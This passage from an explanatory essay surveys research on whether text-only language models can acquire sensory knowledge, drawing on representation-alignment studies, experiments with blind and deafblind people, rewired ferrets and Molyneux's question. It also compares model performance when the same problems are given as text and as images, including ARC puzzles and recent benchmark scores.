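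Balestriero and LeCun then allow records to contain incidental detail, such as a writer's choice of words. Two captions of one photograph usually have only the scene in common, so an encoder that learns from such pairs can ignore the wording. Two damaged copies of one caption also share its wording, so the encoder may use some of its capacity to represent the wording. They think ordinary language models have a similar problem, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share the author's style. They describe this extension to language models as a heuristic and tested it with experiments.

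Researchers trained text encoders of the same basic design on captions from a photograph collection and measured how closely their representations aligned with those of an image encoder. The encoder that learned from pairs of captions scored 0.062, compared with 0.047 for the one that learned from damaged copies and 0.042 for the one that learned by next-word prediction. Chance was 0.010. On a much larger set of web captions, training on pairs needed 1/42 as many samples as next-word prediction to reach about the same alignment. The best encoder trained on pairs, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154.

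These encoders read only text, but captions were paired when they described the same picture. In the web collection, a model also generated two of the three texts for each picture from the picture itself. Information about images therefore reached the encoders indirectly, so the results don't show what encoders could learn from ordinary writing. But the pairing cannot explain everything, because putting two captions of the same picture in one document raised the score for next-word prediction only from 0.042 to 0.043.

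Balestriero and LeCun say the hypothesis is now a theorem. The theorem assumes that every caption identifies its scene exactly, and they acknowledge that real captions describe only part of a photograph. It is more useful for explaining why two models might form similar representations than for predicting that the representations of today's language models will come to match those of vision models.

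### Using one model's directions in another

Two networks could arrange objects in the same way and still use that information differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied how networks use the information. For each word, they calculated which change to a network's internal numbers would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that turns one network's set of changes into another's.

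Researchers fitted a rotation from text-model representations to vision-model representations on 1,446 words and tested it on objects they had left out. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the image representation in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then identified a photograph of a dog as an elephant. When they made a similar change to the representation of only half of a picture, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with less than 0.1% without the change.

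But Qwen3-VL had trained on pictures and text together, which may be why the rotation worked. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 networks trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, never on text. Adding a language model's direction for a category increased the odds of that category about 20-fold. Directions from the image classifiers also worked in the language models.

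The borrowed directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving network's own directions, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related categories, so much of what transferred was general. For instance, pushing the network towards one breed of dog might also make other breeds more likely.

The method failed for DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels and was the main vision model in most of the other comparisons. With a classifier added afterwards, DINOv2 agreed with language models less than a network with random layers did. The image networks for which the method worked were not trained on sentences, but they had learned categories that people chose and named. Their agreement with language models may come more from those categories than from the content of the photographs.

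### Asking a text model to see

Most of these studies take a model's representation while it reads a caption. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, instead had the model write a continuation and averaged its representations over the text it wrote. They used Qwen3, which they describe as trained only on text, and told it to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described.

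Instructing Qwen3 to see moved its representations closer to those of the vision model DINOv2 and further from those of a model trained on sound. Instructing it to hear did the opposite. Neither instruction helped when the model read the caption without writing a continuation. Larger models aligned more closely. Longer continuations also improved alignment, until the text began to drift off the subject.

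One caption gave only the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a special instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other plates of food.

Wang and colleagues tested whether any visual words would have the same effect. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered alignment, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. Removing the sensory words from the model's descriptions also lowered alignment. In a separate test, a version of Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and its score rose from 64.8 to 67.1 when told to imagine seeing the scene.

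The paper's title overstates this result. The measurement covers the words the model has just written, so it may show only that the model wrote a better caption, and better captions increase alignment anyway. Giving the same descriptions to a different language model would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the model had learned from text what the dish looks like, and a measurement taken while it reads a two- or three-word caption misses most of that knowledge.

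### Agreement and ability

The broad agreement between text and vision models is unlikely to be chance, because it disappears when researchers shuffle the captions. But it may come from human choices reflected in both kinds of data, rather than from convergence on reality. People decide what to photograph and write about, and they name things according to their own interests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding the same statistical pattern in two models is not enough to show that either represents the world, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. Murphy and Brostow's experiments are a step toward this.

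Comparing nearest neighbours also misses much of what a person knows about an object. The measure uses still pictures and their captions, so it doesn't test knowledge of what happens next, such as when a tilted cup will spill.

Alignment is also weak evidence of general ability. The 109-million-parameter encoder aligned more closely with a vision model than any language model in its comparison did, although it only turns text into numbers. In tests by Herbst and colleagues, models that were better at arithmetic did not reliably align more closely with vision. A text-only model might therefore reason well or badly regardless of how closely its representations resemble those of a vision model.

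Huh and colleagues predict that if all modalities lead to a common representation, pictures should help to train a better language model, and some amount of image data should be able to replace a given amount of text. Training experiments have so far found that text helps models learn about images more than images help them learn about text. The hypothesis could still be right, because pictures may be a very inefficient source of what language models need, but these results give developers little reason to expect that adding pictures will make a language model much better at reasoning.

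## What people and models know about senses they lack

In the 2021 LessWrong thread about DALL-E, the commenter who thought text was enough for general intelligence pointed to capable deafblind people. People who lack a sense are a useful comparison because someone born blind, much like a text-only model, has to learn about colour from what others say, and psychologists can ask both the same questions. Colour is a better test of what language alone can teach than shape or size, which blind people may know about from touch.

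### Sorting animals without having seen them

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 people who were blind from birth sorted cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Twenty sighted people of similar age and education did the same with printed cards. For each pair of animals, such as dolphin and shark, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile. They then measured how well the two groups' figures agreed, where 1 means that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

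| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | One sighted person and sighted group | One blind person and sighted group | How consistently sighted people named the piles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first column overstates how much any one blind person knew, because averaging over 20 people cancels out individual mistakes. Averaging had the same effect when participants ranked animals by size. The two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but sighted individuals agreed with a second sighted group about 81% of the time, while blind individuals agreed with that group about 50% of the time. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

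Agreement was lowest for colour, although sighted people found it the easiest to describe. (The last column gives roughly the chance that two descriptions of an animal's pile used the same word.) If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, agreement should have been highest for colour.

Kim and colleagues think blind people infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. When they asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had the most different shape, 70% of sighted people chose the wolf, while 63% of blind people chose the gorilla. Half of the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. 55% of the blind participants said sharks had scales, as fish usually do, while 75% of the sighted participants said they had skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference was more accurate than sight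 in this case. Inference works badly for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

Locke had a different explanation, which the researchers could not rule out. A blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect the word to things they have felt, but can connect "white" only to other words. Another possibility is that conversation doesn't contain the information. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed a collection of text and argued that sighted people's language gives blind people little help with animal colours.

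If Locke was right, a text-only model is worse off than a blind person, because it also lacks the idea of "round" that a blind person gets from touch. But if the problem is that people rarely mention facts like the colour of a hippo, more text will fix it. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in at most about 400 million words by age 20, whereas trillions of tokens of training text will include even obscure colour facts many times.

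### Reasoning about colour

A person might understand how colour works without knowing what colour a particular thing is. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Yet both groups thought two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, but two books might well differ.

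Participants could have learned these expectations one object at a time, so the researchers described an imaginary island full of unfamiliar things, such as a green gem that the islanders use for power, and asked whether another one would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers. They expected natural objects of the same kind to share a colour, and manufactured ones too if the colour served a purpose.

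Their reasons were also similar. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat. The participant was wrong about the colour, but the reasoning was sensible. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports senior researcher Marina Bedny's conclusion that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. Critics of language models usually suspect the reverse, that a learner without senses will pick up facts but not understanding.

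Blind people may still make less use of what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when grouping them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. Even an odd association like this seems to be learned partly from language. None of these tests measures whether anyone knows what red looks like, which is the knowledge Jackson's Mary lacked.

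In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, but only one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful, such as a fairy tale book paired with an instruction manual.

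| Compared | Individual estimates, all 60 objects | Average difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 therefore came fairly close to people overall, but it resembled blind people more than sighted people when it had to distinguish objects of the same shape. With only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.23 and 0.60 could be partly due to chance. When asked to justify its answer about the manual, GPT-4 began with "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from writers who could see.

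Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, but other researchers describe GPT-4 as trained on images too. Even a version that accepts only text may have learned from pictures. The result for blind people, who certainly did not learn from pictures, is therefore better evidence of what can be learned from language.

### Bridgman and Keller

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, her hearing and most of her smell and taste to scarlet fever at the age of two. Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for the blind in Boston, taught her to read by sticking labels with raised letters on things such as keys and spoons. She learned to match the labels to the objects, at first apparently by imitation, and later grasped that she could use the words to tell people things. She went on to study arithmetic and geography.

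Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in 1882, at 19 months old. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her palm with a finger alphabet. In the best-known episode, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books.

These two lives are strong evidence that a person can develop high intellectual ability without sight or hearing. Most of what Keller knew reached her as letters, through finger spelling and Braille, which is close to what a text-only model receives. If general intelligence depended on the huge amount of visual data that LeCun counts, she should have been severely disadvantaged.

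But both women learned from more than letters. They could feel objects, move around, eat and be hugged, and their teachers tied the first words to things they were touching. This fits Harnad's view that some words need a basis in the senses and people can learn the rest from descriptions. Keller also used her remaining senses to understand the missing ones. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she wrote that she understood how scarlet differs from crimson because an orange smells different from a grapefruit, a comparison a text-only model can't draw from experience because it has never smelled anything. Both women had also seen and heard for more than a year before their illnesses, and both inherited a human brain shaped by evolution.

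Social contact may matter more than any one sense. In 1950, Alan Turing cited Helen Keller as proof that education doesn't require eyes or legs, provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Xie and Alanwar report that deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned only an early form of the country's new sign language as children do worse on tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. The underlying studies can't separate language from everything else that goes with it, but they suggest that a poor language can hold back even a person with good eyesight. A model can't ask questions while it reads in training, although a deployed model can.

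### What models recover about the senses

By 2021, text-only models had learned something about colour. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the internal representations of colour words in early models such as BERT with a standard colour chart, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had evidently learned from text that red is closer to orange than to green. Language therefore preserves some of the relations among colours, though a model could know these relations without being able to pick out a red object.

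Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge how similar pairs of colours, tastes and four kinds of sound (consonants, pitches, loudnesses and musical timbres) would seem to a person. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six categories. They reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart sound alike. GPT-4's training on images gave it no particular advantage with colours.

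The questions made the task somewhat easier, however, because they identified colours by the codes web designers use to specify amounts of red, green and blue light. A model that has learned what the codes mean can largely work out how similar two colours are by comparing numbers. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on how much information about perception language contains, which is fair if such codes count as language.

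Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested about 4,442 words using ratings from thousands of people on 18 scales. Seven are general, such as how pleasant or concrete the thing a word names is. Six measure how much people experience it through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling.

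The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the people. They checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on images, according to Xu and colleagues | General scales, out of 7 | Senses, out of 6 | Movement, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
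| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models never matched humans on the senses or movement. Movement may be hardest because people rarely write about how they move, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

Xu and colleagues think training on images helped. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in that lead, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and it also caught up with people on taste, which pictures can't convey. On taste, the gap between how well the model agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other was 2.79 standard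 deviations for GPT-3.5, 0.05 for GPT-4, and about five for Gemini, which had also trained on images. Better training in general could explain a good part of GPT-4's improvement.

The ratings are also an unusual test of knowledge, because a model has to predict how people use a numbered scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on a separate set. The correlation between which words the model treated as similar and which words people did rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the English correlation to 0.58.

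The model can hardly have learned what flowers smell like from ratings of a few thousand words, so it probably already had most of the necessary information. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they told a text model to imagine seeing. But training in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings, so part of the gain probably came from learning the rating task itself. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so this isn't clean evidence about learning from text alone. Before the extra training, though, its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so its experience with images had not helped them much.

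### Questions about tastes, elbows and folded paper

In October 2025, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, published 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation. One asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees. Another asks whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back, and another whether frying or steaming fish is louder. The models received only the words, which allowed a fair comparison between text-only models and versions that developers had built from them by adding images:

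| Text-only model | Score, % | Version trained on images | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 38.3 | LLaVA 1.6 | 41.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.0 | LLaVA 1.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL | 51.0 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL | 63.9 |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues call no clear advantage. All four versions improved, so images may help a little, but training on images also involves extra practice at following instructions, which could explain the gain. The best model of any kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, so the differences within pairs are more useful than the scores themselves.

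On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6%, compared with 88% for people, but the researchers used Claude to draft candidate questions, which may have favoured it. Qwen-Max, which the researchers class as text-only, scored 87.9%. A model can learn from text that coffee is bitter without tasting it. On visual questions, people scored 85.2% and the best model, again Qwen-Max, scored 61.1%.

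The models did worst at turning symbols, folding shapes and picturing the positions of limbs. Even after Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions, it averaged 67% on these three groups, compared with 91% for people. The models seem to struggle with spatial reasoning, and still pictures with captions give them little practice at it. They might get more from video, or from moving things and watching what happens.

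Another of their tests did show a benefit from pictures. It checked whether a model represented a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". This is hard to learn from text because opposites appear in similar sentences. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, did best on visual words with 75.4%, ahead of the text-only BERT at 70.4%. On words for the other senses, BERT scored 74.7% and CLIP 65.1%.

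### Ferrets with rewired brains

If a learner can work with any sense, it should cope with signals that arrive by an unusual route. In the 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this in newborn ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. They destroyed some of the places where fibres from the eye normally end and cut off the usual input to a relay station for sound. Fibres from the eye grew into this relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. Cells there began to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the group reported that these cells formed a map of angles, though a less orderly one than in the visual cortex.

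Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals could use the signals. They rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferret to go to one spout when it heard a sound and another when it saw a light, which they showed where the normal half would detect it. Later they showed a light that only the rewired half could detect, and the ferrets went to the light spout. The ferrets lost this ability after the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex on the rewired side.

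The ferret experiment is good evidence for a version of reading (b), that one learning method works on many kinds of data. The auditory cortex had not evolved for vision, yet it organised itself around visual signals well enough to guide behaviour. The ferrets' new vision was less sharp than normal, though, and their ordinary eyes processed images before sending them on, much as a trained encoder does for a model. The ferrets also still needed light, so the result doesn't support reading (c), that text contains enough.

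Brains can also keep their usual organisation when a sense is missing. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that people born blind judged the similarity of birds rather differently from sighted people, but their brains still had areas specialised for living things. The brain may learn the same categories from language and the other senses as from vision, or the specialisation could equally be partly innate. If it is partly innate, human brains are a poor model for a network that starts from random numbers.

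### Seeing with the skin or the ears

Engineers can convey visual information through touch or hearing without surgery. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, connected to a television camera. A bright spot in the picture made the matching point vibrate. With practice, blind users learned to recognise objects such as a telephone. In 1992 Peter Meijer published a system that turns pictures into sound. It scans each picture from left to right in about a second, using higher pitches for higher points and louder tones for brighter ones.

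These devices come close to testing the argument about encoding in people. They convert a picture into signals that the skin or ears do not normally receive, and people learn to identify objects from them. As with models, the code has to be sensible, and both devices keep neighbouring points of the picture close together in place, time or pitch.

Users of the chair also did much better when they controlled the camera themselves, because they could learn how the vibrations changed as they moved it. A model trained on a fixed collection of text can't control its input in this way. The devices transmit very little information. An optic nerve has about 2,500 times as many fibres as the chair had vibrating points, and recognising objects through such a device is slow. These devices show that the brain can learn from visual information received through another sense, but that information comes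 from a camera, so they don't show that a verbal description could replace it.

### Molyneux's question

In the late seventeenth century the Irish writer William Molyneux asked Locke about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he couldn't. If they were right, a person who gets the same information through two senses may not be able to connect them.

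Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in India, in a study they published in 2011. Their five participants, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth with treatable conditions, mostly cataracts. Within two days of surgery, each participant examined a shape made of something like toy building bricks and then had to pick it out from a pair:

| First examined by | Chose by | Correct, % |
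|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98 |
| Sight | Sight | 92 |
| Touch | Sight | 58 |

The participants could tell the shapes apart by sight but could not reliably say which one they had just felt, a task on which guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Locke and Molyneux therefore seem to have been right. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that people who have just gained sight may not yet see solid shapes properly, and that they could have matched one view with another by comparing simple features such as edges. He suggested repeating the test with flat shapes, or letting people move around the objects.

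The participants whom the researchers retested had soon improved a great deal through everyday experience alone, one of them within five days. These results count against a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which representations from two senses would match without any experience of both. They fit a weaker form, in which the representations are similar enough that a person needs only a little experience to connect them.

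A text-only model that receives a camera is in roughly the position of Molyneux's man, but its task is harder because his touch and sight both represent the cube's shape in space, while the word "cube" does not. Han and colleagues used a million captioned pictures to connect a language model to a vision encoder. The children in India needed only days to connect sight with touch, but they already had years of experience handling solid objects.

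## The same problem given as text and as images

Many models accept both text and images, so researchers can give one model the same problem in both forms. If the original form of the information didn't matter once it was encoded, the model should do equally well on both. If it does worse on one, either the encoding lost information the model needed or the model never learned to use what the encoding kept.

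### Typed questions and pictures of them

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as a black-on-white picture of that text. On tests of general knowledge and science, a model's score was usually no more than eight points lower with pictures. Scores fell most on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column shows the results when the model first transcribed the picture and then solved the problem from its own transcript.

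| Score on GSM8K, % | Typed text | Picture | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Only two of the seven models did much worse with pictures. Both scored well from their own transcripts of the pictures, so they could read them. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers also got shorter, averaging 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for pictures across all the tests, so the model was giving an answer without working it out.

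Sun and colleagues sorted about 4,200 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the mistakes with typed text and 16.7% with pictures, and the share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that pictures leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. Stable shares can't establish that, because the total number of errors can rise. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 6% of the arithmetic problems wrong as text and 69% as pictures, and with an increase that large, a type of error with a constant share becomes more than ten times as common.

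Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to typed problems, paired each with a picture of the problem, and trained the model to produce the same solution from the picture. This took about two hours on one processor. The model's score on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its score on typed text stayed about the same. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so its output must already have contained what the model needed. In a variant that also trained the encoder, including the model's wrong solutions in the training data lowered the score by only 1.3 points. The model seems to have learned through practice to write out its working when it sees a picture.

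Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received the same information in two ways. It scored 94.9% when the picture contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the researchers typed the instruction and put only the problem in the picture.

Some encodings lose information. Most of the models did much worse when the researchers shrank the pictures below half size. Several scored zero on a programming test after transcribing the question, probably because their transcripts dropped the indentation, which is part of Python's syntax.

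Scores also depend on how familiar the format is. Changing the font changed scores by up to 47 points, and imitation handwriting lowered them the most. With real scientific articles, most models did better from images of the pages than from the extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the text and 77.3% from the images. Sun and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models on many such documents.

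Van Sprang, Samson and Asano (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, tested 15 models and found none that answered consistently when the same problem was given as text and as an image, even after allowing for misread words. They found no effect of font, perhaps because they measured whether a model's answers agreed, whereas Sun and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct. Models that represented the text and image versions more similarly also answered more consistently.

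These tests use pictures of text, so they provide little evidence about problems that people normally draw. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used four subjects that already have both a written and a visual notation. The 21 models tested frequently performed worse with the visual notation, and their answers to the two versions often disagreed. This loss may happen after the vision encoder has processed the image. In *Blinded by Language*, multimodal models were 10–15% less accurate than the vision networks inside them at tasks such as recognising objects, because the language model failed to use visual information that was available.

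### Coloured grids and rows of numbers

The gap is much larger on the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, while language models usually receive rows of numbers.

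Suppose the examples show that a red line grows downwards until it meets a green floor. The new grid might look like this, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 3 for green:

| Row | What a person sees | What a language model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black, red, black, black | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 2 | black, red, black, black | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 3 | black, black, black, black | 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
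| 4 | green, green, green, green | 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 |

A person sees a line with a gap beneath it. The model gets a sequence of 16 numbers, with red in places 2 and 6, the gap in place 10 and the floor in place 14. The cell directly below another comes four places later in the sequence, or 30 places later if the grid is 30 cells wide. The sequence keeps all the information in the picture, since anyone with the colour key can redraw it. It also adds an order that the colours don't have, because 3 is greater than 2 but green is not greater than red.

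Models use such accidental patterns. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

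Beger and colleagues gave three models 480 simple ARC-style puzzles in both forms. In a further test with pictures, the models could also write and run Python programs:

| Correct grids, % | Numbers | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

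The scores on problems given as pictures understate what the models understood. The models also had to state the rule in words, and with Python available, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of these problems and Gemini for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and they had to answer in numbers even when the question was a picture. The scores on problems given as numbers overstate what the models understood. With Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. How people would do with only the numbers is unknown, but a grid of 900 digits would surely slow them down.

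These models date from 2025, and scores have since risen fast on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from that year. In May 2025 the highest score was 3.0%. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) lists 16.0% for xAI's Grok 4 and 29.4% for a system built around it. By early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). OpenAI's own table of September 2026 gives 95.0%.

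Land's own system scored 72.9% by having models attempt each puzzle as text, as an image and by writing code, on the theory that each form leads to different mistakes. It also made up to 29 attempts per puzzle and had a model compare the reasoning behind them, so we can't tell how much of its 18.7-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro came from the images. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also proposes combining text and images, because it found that models did worse when the grids were simply given as images instead of text.

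### A small network that only sees grids

Hu and colleagues left language out altogether. Their network has 18 million parameters and learned only from ARC puzzles:

1. Enlarge each grid by a random whole number and place it at random on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Cut the canvas into patches of two by two pixels, label each patch with its row and column, and train the network to predict the colour of every pixel in the answer.
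3. For each new puzzle, train the network again on that puzzle's two to four examples, along with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies.
4. Predict the answer from 510 different placements of the grid and keep the two most common results, since ARC allows two attempts.

The network solved 54.5% of the original ARC puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% on the same puzzles, and GPT-5 scored 44.0%. Features borrowed from image processing added 27.7 points in total. Replacing the row and column labels in the final network with a single running number, like the places in the example above, lowered its score by 3.5 points.

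This is good evidence that language isn't necessary for many ARC puzzles, but weak evidence for learning from images, because the network wasn't trained on any photographs. Hu and colleagues built two-dimensional structure into it through its design and the way they moved and resized the grids. Another network, with 7 million parameters and no such visual design, also trained only on ARC and solved 44.6% of the puzzles, so training on each new puzzle probably accounts for much of the success.

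The image network also generalises less well than one would expect from its ARC score. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8.3%, or 11.1% in combination. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts. The image network, trained afresh on generated puzzles, averaged 17.6%, while the language model Qwen3.5-27B, given the puzzles as rows of numbers, averaged 63.5%. The image network scored 38.5% on puzzles about inside and outside, where GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model from OpenAI, scored 33.8%, but it scored 0.1% on puzzles about putting things in order.

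Even Qwen3.5-27B was unreliable. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

High scores on puzzles given as rows of numbers don't show that a model can learn to solve them from text alone, either. The leading models learned from images as well as text, and their developers also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that receives a puzzle as numbers may solve it with skills it learned from pictures or from practice on similar puzzles, so its score shows only that text is enough to state the problem.

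### Strong models that take only text

A better comparison needs a strong model that never trained on images. The closest candidates are in the V4 line from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose main models take in and produce only text. *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article, compares the largest, V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, with three multimodal models:

| Score, % | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
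|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.5 | – | 91.7 | 88.8 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 95.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 89.8 | 91.4 | 81.0 | – |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | – | 91.0 | – |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (long computer tasks) | 67.9 | 75.1 | – | – |

V4-Pro was about level with its rivals in mathematics and programming contests but further behind on long tasks. Its largest deficit was in recalling facts, where it scored 57.9% compared with 75.6% for a rival. A lack of pictures probably doesn't explain that gap, because most such facts are easy to write down.

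*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a smaller model, V4 Flash, scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index after an update in July 2026. The index is a broader measure that combines nine tests of economically useful work. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also scored 50, and Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 57.

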